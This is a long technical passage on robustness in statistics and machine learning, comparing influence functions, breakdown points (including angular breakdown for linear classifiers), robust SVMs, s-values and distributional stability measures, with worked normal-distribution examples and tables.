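We can check the formula for the centre μ of a normal distribution, whose score is (x − μ)/σ². The mean's influence is x − μ, and its product with the score, (x − μ)²/σ², averages 1. The median's influence is 1.253σ in size and has the sign of x − μ, so its product with the score is 1.253|x − μ|/σ. Since |x − μ| averages 0.798σ, this product also averages 1. Both estimates therefore rise by one unit when the whole distribution shifts up by one unit.

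An estimator is consistent in this sense if T equals θ for every distribution in the family, which makes dT/dθ equal to 1. The influence function of a consistent estimator therefore has to satisfy

E[IF·s] = 1

This condition limits how robust an estimator can be. If the influence never exceeds γ in size, the left side is at most γE|s|, so γ must be at least 1/E|s|. This is a lower bound on the gross-error sensitivity of any consistent estimator of this kind. For the centre of a normal distribution the bound is 1.253σ, which the median attains.

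The condition also limits precision. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average of IF² divided by the number of observations. Nagy applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the condition to show that the average of IF² is at least one over the Fisher information. An estimator reaches that limit only if its influence function is the score divided by the Fisher information. For the centre of a normal distribution, this is x − μ, the influence function of the mean. It is unbounded, so the most precise estimator has no protection against outliers.

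Hampel fixed a limit on the gross-error sensitivity and looked for the most precise estimator within it. Nagy's notes prove that the best influence function is, up to a constant factor, the score shifted and then clipped at −b and b, with the shift chosen so that the clipped score averages zero. For the centre of a normal distribution, the estimate is the value from which the clipped deviations add up to zero. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), Huber had arrived at estimators between the mean and the median by asking which ones are most robust for contaminated normal data. The following figures are for σ = 1.

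| Estimator of the normal centre | Gross-error sensitivity | Variance times sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| Deviations clipped at 1 | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Deviations clipped at 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| Mean | infinite | 1.00 |

Clipping at 1.5 increases variance by 4 percent and reduces the maximum influence from infinity to less than 40 percent above its lowest possible value.

### Following the parameter and resisting the outlier

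In robust statistics, an estimate should change by the same amount as θ when the whole distribution moves, but hardly change when a small part of the data is wrong. In the simple example, where class 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the median of the class-0 training data meets both requirements.

| Change to the class-0 training data | Move in the mean | Move in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of readings become 10 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
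| 5 percent of readings become 1,000 | 50 | 0.066 |
| Every reading rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Parameter sensitivity is the derivative of a classifier's accuracy with respect to θ, a parameter of the data distribution such as the class-0 mean. Ideally it is 0, because accuracy should not change with the parameter. A learner's estimates can still follow θ while its accuracy stays constant, since the estimates used to build a rule and the accuracy of that rule are different quantities.

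The two theories also need different safeguards against useless solutions. An estimator that always returns 3 has an influence function of zero, but the consistency condition excludes it. A rule that assigns every input to class 0 has zero sensitivity to the means and standard deviations, and no condition on its derivatives excludes it, so we have to reject it for its accuracy of 0.5. S is therefore useful only when combined with a minimum accuracy requirement.

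What counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the analysis. Nagy's notes use measurements of 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1, of which 43 belong to the main sequence and four are giants. The giants shift the average and distort an ellipse drawn from the sample covariances so much that it no longer describes the other stars. A robust estimate is therefore better for studying the main sequence, but the giants are real stars, and it would be wrong to discount them when estimating the average of the whole cluster.

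### The influence function of a fixed rule's risk

A rule's risk is also a function of the distribution, so it has an influence function of its own. Nagy works out the general case for the probability P(A) of a fixed set A. Its influence function is 1 − P(A) for points in A and −P(A) for all others. If A is the set of cases that a fixed rule gets wrong, P(A) is its risk under 0–1 loss, and therefore

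IF(x; R, P) = ℓ(x) − R

where x now includes the true class. The influence function takes only two values, 1 − R for a mistake and −R for a correct decision, so it never exceeds 1 in size for any rule.

For a rule that beats a coin toss, the gross-error sensitivity equals the rule's accuracy, 1 − R. It is 0.789 for rule 1, 0.777 for rule 2 and 0.841 for the best rule in the simple example. It's a poor guide for choosing between rules, because the least accurate rule has the lowest sensitivity. A perfect rule's accuracy can fall the most when cases it gets right are replaced by cases it gets wrong. But there may be no cases that it gets wrong, and then its influence function is zero.

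The bound limits how much outliers can reduce accuracy in deployment. If 5 percent of the cases are replaced by ones the rule gets wrong, accuracy in the simple example falls from 0.841 to 0.799, however extreme the new inputs are. But in training data, it matters a great deal whether an outlier is at 10 or at 1,000.

Substituting the influence function ℓ − R into the formula that links it to the score gives the earlier covariance of loss and score. The derivatives used to compute S are therefore averages of this two-valued function, weighted by the score. Rules 1 and 2 have almost the same values of ℓ − R, but they make their mistakes at different inputs. Unlike the gross-error sensitivity, S depends on where the mistakes occur.

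### The same shift before and after training

Let R(P, Q) be the risk on distribution Q of the rule that a learner produces from distribution P. Blanchet and colleagues write the risk from contaminated data in this form, with a rule that depends on the contaminated sample and a loss averaged over the clean population. The influence of training data on the error is a derivative of R with respect to P, which training contamination changes, while parameter sensitivity is a derivative with respect to Q, which a deployment shift changes.

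As before, the learner in the simple example places the boundary midway between the two class averages. If 5 percent of the class-0 training readings are replaced by the value 10, the class-0 average rises from 0 to 0.5 and the boundary moves from 1 to 1.25. Accuracy on clean deployment data then falls from 0.8413 to 0.8339, a loss of 0.0075. If the training data are clean and the class-0 mean rises by the same 0.5 in deployment instead, the loss is 0.075, ten times as large.

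Before training, a shift in the mean affects accuracy only by moving the boundary. Accuracy is flat at the best boundary, so a shift of t lowers it by only about 0.030t². A shift at deployment moves the inputs themselves and lowers accuracy by about 0.121t for small t. The second loss is roughly 4/t times the first, so the factor is not always ten. The losses below are exact for the same learner.

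| Share of class-0 readings at 10 | Move in the class-0 mean | Loss if only training data change | Loss if only deployment data change | Regret if only deployment data change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0127 | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0.0749 | 0.0070 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.0290 | 0.1707 | 0.0208 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.1027 | 0.3413 | 0 |

A deployment shift of 0.5 produces a regret of 0.0070 (the gap to the best rule for the new distribution), about the same as the contamination does. In both cases the boundary is 0.25 from where it should be, because contamination moves it from 1 to 1.25, while the shift leaves it at 1 and moves the best position to 1.25. No new boundary could recover the rest of the loss in deployment.

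The factor is also about ten for rule 1, but the regrets no longer match. Suppose a learner estimates the mean and standard deviation of each class from its training data, and 5 percent of the class-1 readings become 30. The estimated class-1 mean rises from 9 to 10.05 and the standard deviation from 4 to 6.01. The learner then chooses class 1 for readings between 4.02 and 32.28, whereas rule 1 chooses it between 3.65 and 18.78. The upper boundary moves by more than 13, but accuracy on clean data falls by only 0.006 because few inputs of either class are above 18.78.

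If class 1 really becomes normal with mean 10.05 and standard deviation 6.01 in deployment, rule 1's accuracy falls by 0.060. Its regret is 0.028, more than four times the accuracy lost to the contamination. Many class-1 inputs now lie above 18.78, so a misplaced upper boundary reduces accuracy more under the new distribution than under the old one. The regret and the loss from contamination agree only for changes so small that the curvature of the accuracy curve barely changes.

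Contamination that raises the average error rate only slightly can also change the error rate of each class by more. When the boundary in the simple example moves from 1 to 1.25, the error rate falls from 15.9 to 10.6 percent for class 0 and rises from 15.9 to 22.7 percent for class 1, so the two changes nearly cancel in the average. If class 1 were a disease and missing it were worse than a false alarm, a boundary at 1 wouldn't minimise the expected loss, and the contamination would have a first-order effect on that loss.

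Any learner that isn't designed to find the most accurate rule is exposed in the same way. Suppose class 1 makes up only 20 percent of cases, but the learner still uses the midpoint between the averages. The best boundary is then at 1.693. If 5 percent of the class 0 readings are faulty readings of 10, the learner's boundary moves closer to the best one and the error falls from 0.159 to 0.130. If the faulty readings are −10 instead, the boundary moves to 0.75 and the error rises to 0.202. Whether bad data helps or harms is a matter of chance, and the size of the effect is proportional to the share of bad data when that share is small.

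### Influence functions for discriminant analysis

Statisticians have derived these effects for discriminant analysis, which estimates the centre and spread of each class and builds a classification rule from them. Croux and Dehon (2001) replace the usual averages and covariances with robust estimates, and derive influence functions for the rule's coefficients and its classification error. Within the family of estimators they consider, the estimator with the lowest gross-error sensitivity for the class centres also minimises the largest effect an outlier can have on the classification error.

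Joossens (2006) proves in the doctoral thesis *Robust Discriminant Analysis* that the first-order influence on the error vanishes when the learner arrives at the most accurate rule. Joossens contaminates only the training data and measures the error on clean data, so contamination can't lower the error below its minimum, and the influence function can't be negative anywhere. The influence function also averages zero over the clean distribution, and a function that is never negative and averages zero must be zero almost everywhere.

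The thesis therefore uses a second-order influence function, IF₂, which is the second derivative of the error with respect to the contaminated share. For a small share ε of contamination, the error is approximately

R + ½ε²·IF₂

In the simple example, if ε is the share of class-0 readings that become x, IF₂ is 0.0605x². When 5 percent of class-0 readings become 10, the predicted added error is 0.0076, close to the exact value of 0.0075. If the learner uses medians instead of averages, IF₂ no longer grows with x and never exceeds 0.095. The same contamination then adds only about 0.0001 to the error.

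Joossens also lets the learner estimate the class frequencies, so an extra class-0 example moves the class-0 mean and makes class 0 look more common. With ε now a share of all the training data, her formula for one numerical input gives IF₂ = 0.242(x + 1)² for the simple example. An extra example at −1 is harmless because its two effects on the boundary cancel. An example at 0, the class mean, has some influence because it still changes the estimated frequency.

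This explains why, in the thesis, a sufficiently extreme outlier still affects the error even though some robust estimators give it no weight when locating the class. The outlier still counts towards the class frequency. Its effect is bounded with these estimators, but grows without limit with ordinary averages and covariances.

The thesis compares two robust methods, each designed to withstand up to 25 percent bad data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator relies on the most compact part of the data. S-estimators, in the version the thesis uses, reduce an observation's weight smoothly as its distance from the centre grows. Both methods bound the influence of outliers on the error. But with the MCD, observations quite close to the class centres can have a large influence, so its maximum influence is much higher than the S-estimator's. When three classes lie in a row, outliers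 in the middle class generally do the most harm, because moving its centre affects the boundaries on both sides.

Protection against outliers slightly reduces accuracy on clean data. A rule learned from a finite sample has slightly misplaced boundaries, and Joossens shows that the resulting expected loss of accuracy can be written in terms of the average of IF₂. In the simple example with 100 training examples per class, the expected loss is 0.0006 with averages and 0.00095 with medians. Using medians therefore increases the loss by about 0.0003 on clean data, but reduces it by 0.0074 when 5 percent of the class-0 readings are at 10.

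Croux, Filzmoser and Joossens (2008), in *Classification Efficiencies for Robust Linear Discriminant Analysis*, use second-order influence functions to make this comparison for general linear discriminant analysis. They find that an appropriate robust estimator loses little classification efficiency when the classes are normally distributed, and their finite-sample simulations confirm this.

Outliers are harder to analyse when the classification rule has curved boundaries, as it does when the classes have different covariance matrices. Croux and Joossens (2005), in *Influence of observations on the misclassification probability in quadratic discriminant analysis*, contaminate one class at a time and keep the class sizes fixed. They use the resulting influence functions as a diagnostic tool to find the training examples that most affect the error rate. An analyst can then check those examples,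 but the tool doesn't show whether an influential example is wrong.

### Learners that minimise a loss

Many modern learners don't estimate means or spreads. They choose a list of weights w that minimises an average training loss, often with a penalty of λ|w|²/2 to keep the weights small. At the minimum, the slope of the whole objective is zero. Putting a small share ε of the data at example z changes the slope by ε(g(z) − ḡ), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss at z and ḡ is its average. The weights have to move to bring the slope back to zero, which gives

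IF(z; w) = −H⁻¹(g(z) − ḡ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective.

The formula shows which losses limit the influence of bad data. For the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class, the gradient is the input times an error of at most 1. The influence on the weights is therefore at most 2K/λ if no input vector is longer than K and there is a penalty of strength λ. Some boosting methods, which combine many simple rules, use the exponential loss. Its slope grows exponentially as a prediction gets worse, so a mislabelled example can have far more influence.

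In the simple example, logistic regression without a penalty models the log-odds of class 1 as a straight line in x, which has slope 2 and crosses zero at 1 when the data are clean. If 5 percent of the class-0 readings become 10, refitting the model moves the boundary to about 1.13, half as far as the midpoint rule's boundary moves, and lowers accuracy by about 0.002. But the slope falls to about 0.6. An input at 2 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.88, and the refitted model gives it only 0.63. The contamination therefore makes the model's probabilities seriously misleading while barely changing its decisions.

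The influence function greatly overstates the change in slope. Multiplied by 5 percent, it predicts a slope of −1.4, which would reverse the rule's decisions. The formula assumes that H stays constant as the weights change, but here the weights change far too much for that assumption to hold.

For neural networks, researchers use the same formula to trace a prediction back to the training examples that contributed to it. They multiply the influence on the weights by the gradient of the prediction's loss, which estimates how that loss would change if an example counted more or less in training. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. In practice, training often stops before a minimum, many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, and H is too large to compute exactly for a big network. The scores are therefore approximations, which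 researchers can check by retraining without the suspected examples. Even an exact score would measure how the training data affects a prediction, not how the trained network's accuracy changes when the population changes.

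## How does it differ from the breakdown point?

The breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimate can take before it becomes useless. The influence function doesn't measure this, because it applies to a vanishingly small share of bad data. For a finished classifier, we can likewise ask how large a change in the data distribution at deployment would make it fail, and the answer can differ a lot from what its sensitivity suggests.

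### Breakdown of an estimate

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, introduced the breakdown point for a sequence of estimators, and based his theory of robustness on the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within a Prokhorov distance of ε if we can pair up their values so that all but a share ε of the pairs differ by at most ε. This allows for small errors in every observation, such as rounding, and for gross errors in a few. Most later work uses a simpler model, in which a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution H and the rest from P. Hampel considers that model too narrow in theory but accepts that it captures the most important deviations. The breakdown point is then

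ε* = the smallest ε for which some H can move T((1 − ε)P + εH) arbitrarily far from T(P)

The breakdown point of the mean is 0, because even a tiny share of the data can move the mean arbitrarily far if its values are extreme enough. The median has a breakdown point of ½.

Davies and Gather (2005) trace the simplified version of the breakdown point for finite samples to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. An adversary replaces m of the n observations with any values, and the breakdown point is the smallest m/n that can move the estimate without limit. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) gives it as 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. Other authors report the largest m/n for which the estimate stays bounded, which with 100 observations is 0 for the mean and 49/100 for the median.

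An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be poor. One that always returns zero has a breakdown point of one, as *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) points out. Statisticians therefore also require that the estimate moves with the data when all the data move together. This requirement still isn't enough when each observation consists of many measurements. The same paper considers an estimator that takes the median of each of d measurements separately. This estimator has a breakdown point of ½, but its error under contamination can grow with √d, while the best attainable error doesn't grow with d. If 5 percent of the data are extreme in all of 100 independent measurements with standard deviation 1, each median moves by 0.066 and the estimated centre moves by 0.66.

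### The maximum-bias curve

The maximum bias b(ε) is the furthest that a share ε of bad data can move an estimate:

b(ε) = sup over H of |T((1 − ε)P + εH) − T(P)|

For the median of a normal distribution, the worst contamination puts all the bad values far out on the same side. The median then moves to the point t where (1 − ε)F(t) = ½, so

b(ε) = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

The curve starts with a slope of 1.253σ, the median's gross-error sensitivity, and goes to infinity at the breakdown point, ε = ½. Under regularity conditions, the initial slope also equals the gross-error sensitivity for other estimators. The slope can be larger than the sensitivity, as it is for some extensions of the median to several dimensions. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) defines the breakdown point from the same curve, but warns that statisticians can calculate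 it only for some estimators and distributions.

Suppose the learner in the simple example, with means 0 and 2, puts the boundary midway between the two class medians and assigns inputs below it to class 0. The table shows the worst possible effect of contaminating the class-0 training data, calculated from the formula above.

| Bad share of class-0 data | Move in the median predicted from the slope | Largest actual move | Lowest accuracy on clean data |
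|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.841 |
| 12.5% | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.840 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.431 | 0.836 |
| 40% | 0.501 | 0.967 | 0.814 |
| 48% | 0.602 | 1.769 | 0.758 |
| 50% | 0.627 | unlimited | 0.500 |

Hampel's rule of thumb for linear extrapolation holds only roughly for the median. Linear extrapolation underestimates the median's shift by 13 percent at a quarter of the breakdown point and by 27 percent at half, errors about as large as those for the accuracy of a fixed classifier. Accuracy is affected much less than the median. At half the breakdown point, the median is off by 0.43 standard deviations, but the classifier has lost less than 0.006 of its accuracy.

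Unlimited error is a very lenient definition of failure, since an estimate can be useless long before its error becomes unlimited. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) generalises the finite-sample breakdown point and develops confidence intervals for the generalised version. It also notes that machine-learning researchers have used influence functions to approximate the maximum-bias curve of a given dataset. If we set the failure threshold for the median-based classifier at an accuracy of 0.8, it fails when 43.6 percent of the class-0 data are bad.

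### An infinite error is not the worst outcome

Suppose that 5 percent of the class-0 training readings are at 100. A learner that uses medians moves its boundary from 1 to 1.033, and its accuracy falls by about 0.0001. A learner that uses means computes a class-0 mean of 5 and moves its boundary to 3.5. If it still assigns everything below the boundary to class 0, its accuracy falls to 0.533.

But the class-0 average is now above the class-1 average, so a learner that assigns each input to the nearer average would swap the two sides and have an accuracy of 0.467. The table compares the two learners as the faulty readings become more extreme.

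| Value of the faulty 5 percent | Boundary | Accuracy if class 0 stays below | Accuracy with the nearer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| 30 | 1.75 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.695 | 0.305 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For the nearer-average learner, the most harmful readings are just above 40, where the two averages cross and accuracy drops from 0.739 to 0.261. More extreme readings push the boundary away from the data, so the learner gives nearly every input the same class and is right half the time. An attacker who tried to make the estimated mean as wrong as possible would do less damage than one who stopped at 41. The classical breakdown point does not distinguish between the two learners or between the two attacks, because the mean has a breakdown point of zero.

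Logistic regression reverses at the same reading. At a slope of zero, the gradient with respect to the slope is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so the fitted slope changes sign exactly when the averages cross. In a sample with 100 class-0 readings, a single reading above about 200 is enough to reverse the classifier.

### Counting a reversed direction as breakdown

*Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point* (Zhao, Yu and Liu, 2018) shows that a linear classifier may fail without ever breaking down under the classical definition. Such a classifier assigns x to a class according to the sign of b + β·x, where β is a list of weights and b is an offset. Multiplying b and β by ten changes no decisions, so a classifier with a very large β can still perform well. For common losses, β also stays finite however extreme the outliers are, if the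 learner penalises large weights or no boundary separates the training classes perfectly.

In their toy example, two classes of 100 points each are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with unit variances, which makes them as hard to separate as the classes in the simple example. They replaced one point of the first class with an outlier near (−240, 0). This turned the boundaries from logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and AdaBoost, a boosting method with an exponential loss, almost at right angles to the best boundary. All three methods had an error of about 0.45, yet their weights remained finite. Each method's β pointed more than 90 degrees away from the best direction. A classifier with such a β has an error of at least 0.5 on the full distribution, so the slightly lower error here presumably comes from chance in a small sample.

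If the loss grows without limit, a distant outlier on the wrong side of the boundary adds more loss than any number of ordinary mistakes. The learner then has to turn the boundary, choosing a direction that puts the outlier on the right side. If the outlier is placed opposite the best direction β₀, the only directions that do this are at least 90 degrees away from β₀.

Zhao and colleagues therefore define the angular breakdown point as the smallest share of contaminated training data that makes β·β₀ zero or negative. When β₀ is unknown, they use the direction learned from the uncontaminated sample. They prove that the angular breakdown point is 1/n for linear classifiers with an unbounded loss, including logistic regression, the SVM and least squares.

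A bounded loss limits what each outlier can contribute. Let C be the upper limit of the loss, and let δ be how much higher the lowest average loss, including any penalty, is among directions that count as broken down than among the other directions. Breakdown provably takes at least about nδ/(4C) outliers, so the number grows with the sample size n. Lowering C can also reduce δ, so a loss with a lower limit isn't necessarily more robust.

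Kernel methods can also protect against outliers. They draw curved boundaries by mapping the inputs to a space with more dimensions and using a flat boundary there. A Gaussian kernel maps every input to a point at the same distance from the origin, so no outlier can be extreme in the new space, and the learner can be robust even with an unbounded loss. A polynomial kernel doesn't limit this distance, and if its space has d dimensions, d outliers can be enough for breakdown.

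To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 points per class, with ten measurements per point, and moved one point progressively farther away. At the most extreme position, logistic regression, the SVM and AdaBoost did about as well as random guessing, while a bounded sigmoid loss stayed close to the best attainable error. AdaBoost deteriorated fastest and the SVM slowest, but the angular breakdown point is 1/n for all three, so it does not reflect this difference. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* raises a similar doubt about whether the classical breakdown point can separate AdaBoost from a boosting method based on logistic loss, although AdaBoost is known to be less robust.

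The 90-degree limit also allows large losses of accuracy. In the toy example, a boundary that has turned by 80 degrees but still passes midway between the classes doesn't count as broken down, even though its accuracy is only 0.569, compared with 0.841 for the best boundary. The definition also leaves out the offset. The learner in the previous table that keeps class 0 below the boundary never reverses its direction, but its accuracy also falls to 0.5. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) notes that other researchers have extended the angular definition to more than two classes.

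### Support vector machines that discard examples

In *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014) keep the classical definition and count a classifier as broken down when its function f or its offset b can grow without limit. They study an SVM that ignores the training examples it fits worst, which make up a chosen share μ of the total. A second setting, ν, ensures that at least a share ν − μ of the examples help determine the boundary.

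If r is the share of the rarer class and μ is less than r/2, the method tolerates a share μ of outliers as long as

ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ)

This is the exact breakdown point of f, under the convention that reports the largest share of outliers tolerated. The condition comes from counting the remaining clean examples. Of the m training examples, rm belong to the rarer class. An attacker can replace μm of these, and in the worst case the method keeps the outliers and discards another μm clean examples, leaving (r − 2μ)m. The method represents each class by weighted averages of its examples. Because the weights are limited, each average needs at least (ν − μ)m/2 examples. If enough clean examples remain, the outliers can't move the result arbitrarily far.

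With equally frequent classes, a method that discards 10 percent of the examples can have ν − μ up to 0.6, but one that discards 20 percent is limited to 0.2. Tolerating 25 percent or more false examples is impossible, because they could then make up half of one class. The median-based classifier has the same limit, since 50 percent of class 0 is 25 percent of all the data. For kernels such as the Gaussian, the result also covers the offset b, but with unbounded kernels b may break down slightly earlier.

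Kanamori and colleagues checked the inequality on 200 points arranged in two spirals. They added outliers 30 times for each combination of settings and recorded the worst result. When the settings violated the inequality, f became large and the test error approached 0.5. But a linear classifier, which can't separate two spirals, had an error of about 0.5 even on clean data, so a classifier can be useless without having broken down.

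The local and global measures can give different results for the same learner. Some convex losses are robust by the local measure, because their influence functions are bounded, but not by the global measure, the breakdown point.

### The smallest shift that makes a fixed rule fail

All these definitions concern a rule learned from bad data. For a rule already in use, the corresponding measure is the smallest change in the deployment distribution that lowers its accuracy to a stated level. We have to choose that level because accuracy is bounded, so it has no natural point of failure like an estimate going to infinity. We also have to specify which changes are possible.

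If an arbitrary share ε of cases can be replaced, the worst replacements are cases that the rule gets wrong. Accuracy falls from A to (1 − ε)A and reaches a level a when

ε = 1 − a/A

The simple example starts with an accuracy of 0.841, so 40.6 percent of the cases have to be bad before accuracy falls to 0.5. For the two rules with classes centred at 0 and 9, the figures are 36.6 percent for rule 1 and 35.6 percent for rule 2. A rule's boundaries affect this percentage only through the rule's accuracy. Accuracy also falls linearly with ε, so the derivative at zero predicts the point of failure exactly.

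Extrapolation is less reliable for shifts in the parameters. For the class-1 mean in the simple example, it gave 2.8 instead of 2. Most published measures of this kind reweight or move the existing cases, rather than replacing cases arbitrarily or changing a few named parameters.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how much a population has to change before a statistical finding, such as a positive average effect, reaches zero. They measure the change by KL divergence and define

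s = the largest value of exp(−D(P‖P₀)) among distributions P for which the estimated quantity is zero

A value of s near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding. For the mean of a variable Z, they show that s is the smallest value of E[exp(λZ)] over all λ. If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals exp(−μ²/(2σ²)). They recommend treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on the size of the expected shift. For a normal variable, the warning applies when the mean is within about one standard deviation of zero.

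Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute the s-value for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same fitted slope of 0.5 and the same p-value but look very different on a graph. The s-value is 0.465 for the first dataset, 0.63 for the second, which follows a curve, and 0 for the fourth. In the fourth, ten points share one value of x and a single distant point determines the slope. No reweighting of these points can bring the slope to zero, so the finding counts as perfectly stable. Yet changing the distant point's y-value could give the line any slope, so the slope's breakdown point is 1/11. Gupta and Rothenhäusler are aware of this difference and stress that they are concerned with changes in the population, not outliers.

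They also propose a version in which only the distribution of chosen variables can change. When only the distribution of x can change, the first dataset's s-value falls from 0.465 to 0, because its points scatter around a straight line and a different mix of x-values wouldn't alter the slope much. The second dataset's s-value stays at 0.63, because the slope of a line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

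*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an extension to prediction by Namkoong and colleagues, who look for the smallest shift that makes a model's error unacceptable. DRO instead fixes the size of the shift and finds the worst risk. According to the survey, fixing the risk is preferable because users don't have to specify the size of an uncertainty set in advance. An unacceptable error rate is often easier to specify than an expected KL divergence.

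Under 0–1 loss, however, the result of reweighting again depends only on the error rate. For a rule with error rate r, the s-value for falling to an accuracy of 0.5 is 2√(r(1 − r)), or 0.73 in the simple example. By the 0.6 guideline, any classifier with an accuracy between 50 and 90 percent would count as unstable. The guideline wasn't meant for this purpose, so this is weak evidence that the classifiers are unstable.

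### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of change, moving cases and reweighting them. Its measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that raises a fixed model's risk to a stated level. That size is θ₁ times the squared distance the inputs move, plus θ₂ times a divergence for the change in weights. The true classes stay the same. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and if θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can.

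For 0–1 loss the calculation is fairly simple, because moving a case changes the loss only if the case crosses a decision boundary. Each case therefore either stays in place or moves the shortest distance to a wrong decision, and finding the total movement becomes an optimisation over a single number.

In the simple example with movement only, the smallest change that lowers accuracy to 0.5 pushes every correctly classified input within 1 of the boundary just across it. The average squared movement is 0.127. Lowering all of class 1 by 2 also gives an accuracy of 0.5, but the average squared movement is 2, almost sixteen times as much. The distance to failure under this measure is therefore much shorter than under an ordinary shift of a mean, and a real population is unlikely to change in the way that requires the least movement.

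Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a logistic regression model and 200 points in two classes. A few points near the boundary received very large weights when they allowed only reweighting, and many points moved a long way when they allowed only movement. Allowing both gave more moderate changes, which they consider a more realistic test.

The researchers then compared small neural networks that predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 a year. One was trained in the ordinary way, one with adversarial training, and one with a method that gives more weight to cases with high losses. Both special methods made the networks more stable than ordinary training did. Which network was most stable depended on how the researchers measured the size of a change to the data. Adversarial training helped most when moving cases counted as a small change, and the weighted method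 helped most when reweighting cases did. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19.

The measure can also show which input a model depends on most, by letting only one input change at a time. When failure was defined as a 40 percent error rate, an indicator for American Indian race was among the inputs to which the income models were most sensitive. The neural network was right for 82 percent of people overall but only 72 percent in the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training on the American Indian indicator alone raised accuracy for the worst-performing group more than training on all the racial indicators did.

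In the income task, logistic regression was less sensitive to individual inputs than the neural network, and the two had almost the same accuracy. In the insurance task, the neural network was less sensitive, but it was also more accurate (71 percent versus 67 percent). It therefore started four percentage points further from the 40 percent error rate that counted as failure for both models, which may explain part of its apparent stability.

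### When the derivative and the distance disagree

A derivative depends on the density of inputs at the boundary, while the distance to failure depends on all the inputs that cross the boundary before the rule fails. The table compares the two measures for rules 1 and 2, taking an accuracy of 0.7 as failure. The figures come from the normal formulas, and "predicted" means the rule's accuracy minus 0.7, divided by the size of its derivative.

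| Change that lowers accuracy to 0.7 | Rule 1, predicted | Rule 1, actual | Rule 2, predicted | Rule 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the class-1 standard deviation | 2.67 | 2.57 | 3.81 | 2.83 |
| Rise in the class-0 mean | 4.98 | 5.19 | 3.81 | 3.97 |
| Fall in the class-1 frequency | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

Only the prediction for rule 2 and the class-1 standard deviation is far off, because rule 2's derivative grows as class 1 spreads out. Based on the derivatives, rule 2 should withstand a 43 percent larger rise in this standard deviation than rule 1, but the true difference is 10 percent. The predictions for class frequencies are exact because a fixed rule's accuracy is linear in them.

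The derivative can also be zero when failure is close. This happens in the simple example when both class means rise together. It also happens when a narrow gap separates the classes, because accuracy doesn't change until the shift is large enough to cross the gap.

The opposite happens when a small, dense group lies next to the boundary. Suppose that 2 percent of all cases in the simple example are class-1 inputs clustered around 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the rest of class 1 is as before. If all of class 1 moves down, accuracy initially falls at a rate of 0.60 per unit, five times as fast as without the cluster. Yet accuracy doesn't fall to 0.5 until class 1 has moved by 1.97, almost as far as without the cluster, whereas extrapolating from the initial rate gives 0.57. The extrapolation is so far off because the cluster accounts for at most 2 percentage points of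 accuracy, and nearly all of that is lost after a move of 0.03.

The choice of failure limit can also change which of two rules is further from failure. If we set the limit at 0.75 instead of 0.7, rule 1 withstands a slightly larger rise in the class-1 standard deviation than the other rule does (1.12 against 1.10).

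## Which definitions of robustness do machine-learning papers use?

Machine-learning researchers usually define robustness by how well a classifier performs when something changes by a limited amount. What changes may be the whole population, each input separately, or the training examples. The table sorts the common definitions and includes the three measures from the earlier sections for comparison.

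| Definition | What changes | When | How its size is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sensitivity | Distribution parameters | After training | Units of the parameter | Rate |
| Influence function | Training data | Before training | Share of data moved to one point | Rate |
| Breakdown point | Training data | Before training | Share of data replaced | Smallest change that causes failure |
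| Learning from corrupted data | Training data | Before training | Share of data replaced | Worst case |
| Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) | Whole distribution | After training | Divergence, transport distance or limits on averages | Worst case |
| Adversarial risk | Each input | After training | Distance each input moves | Average over inputs of the worst case for each |
| Certified radius | Each input | After training | Distance the input moves | Guaranteed minimum |
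| Accuracy under corruptions | Each input, at random | After training | Strength of the corruption | Average |
| Accuracy under natural shift | Population | After training | Usually not measured | One observed value |

### Distributionally robust optimization

DRO chooses the rule whose worst expected loss over an uncertainty set is smallest. If w stands for the numbers that define the rule and B for the set of distributions, the problem is

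min over w, max over Q in B, of E_Q[ℓ(w, x)]

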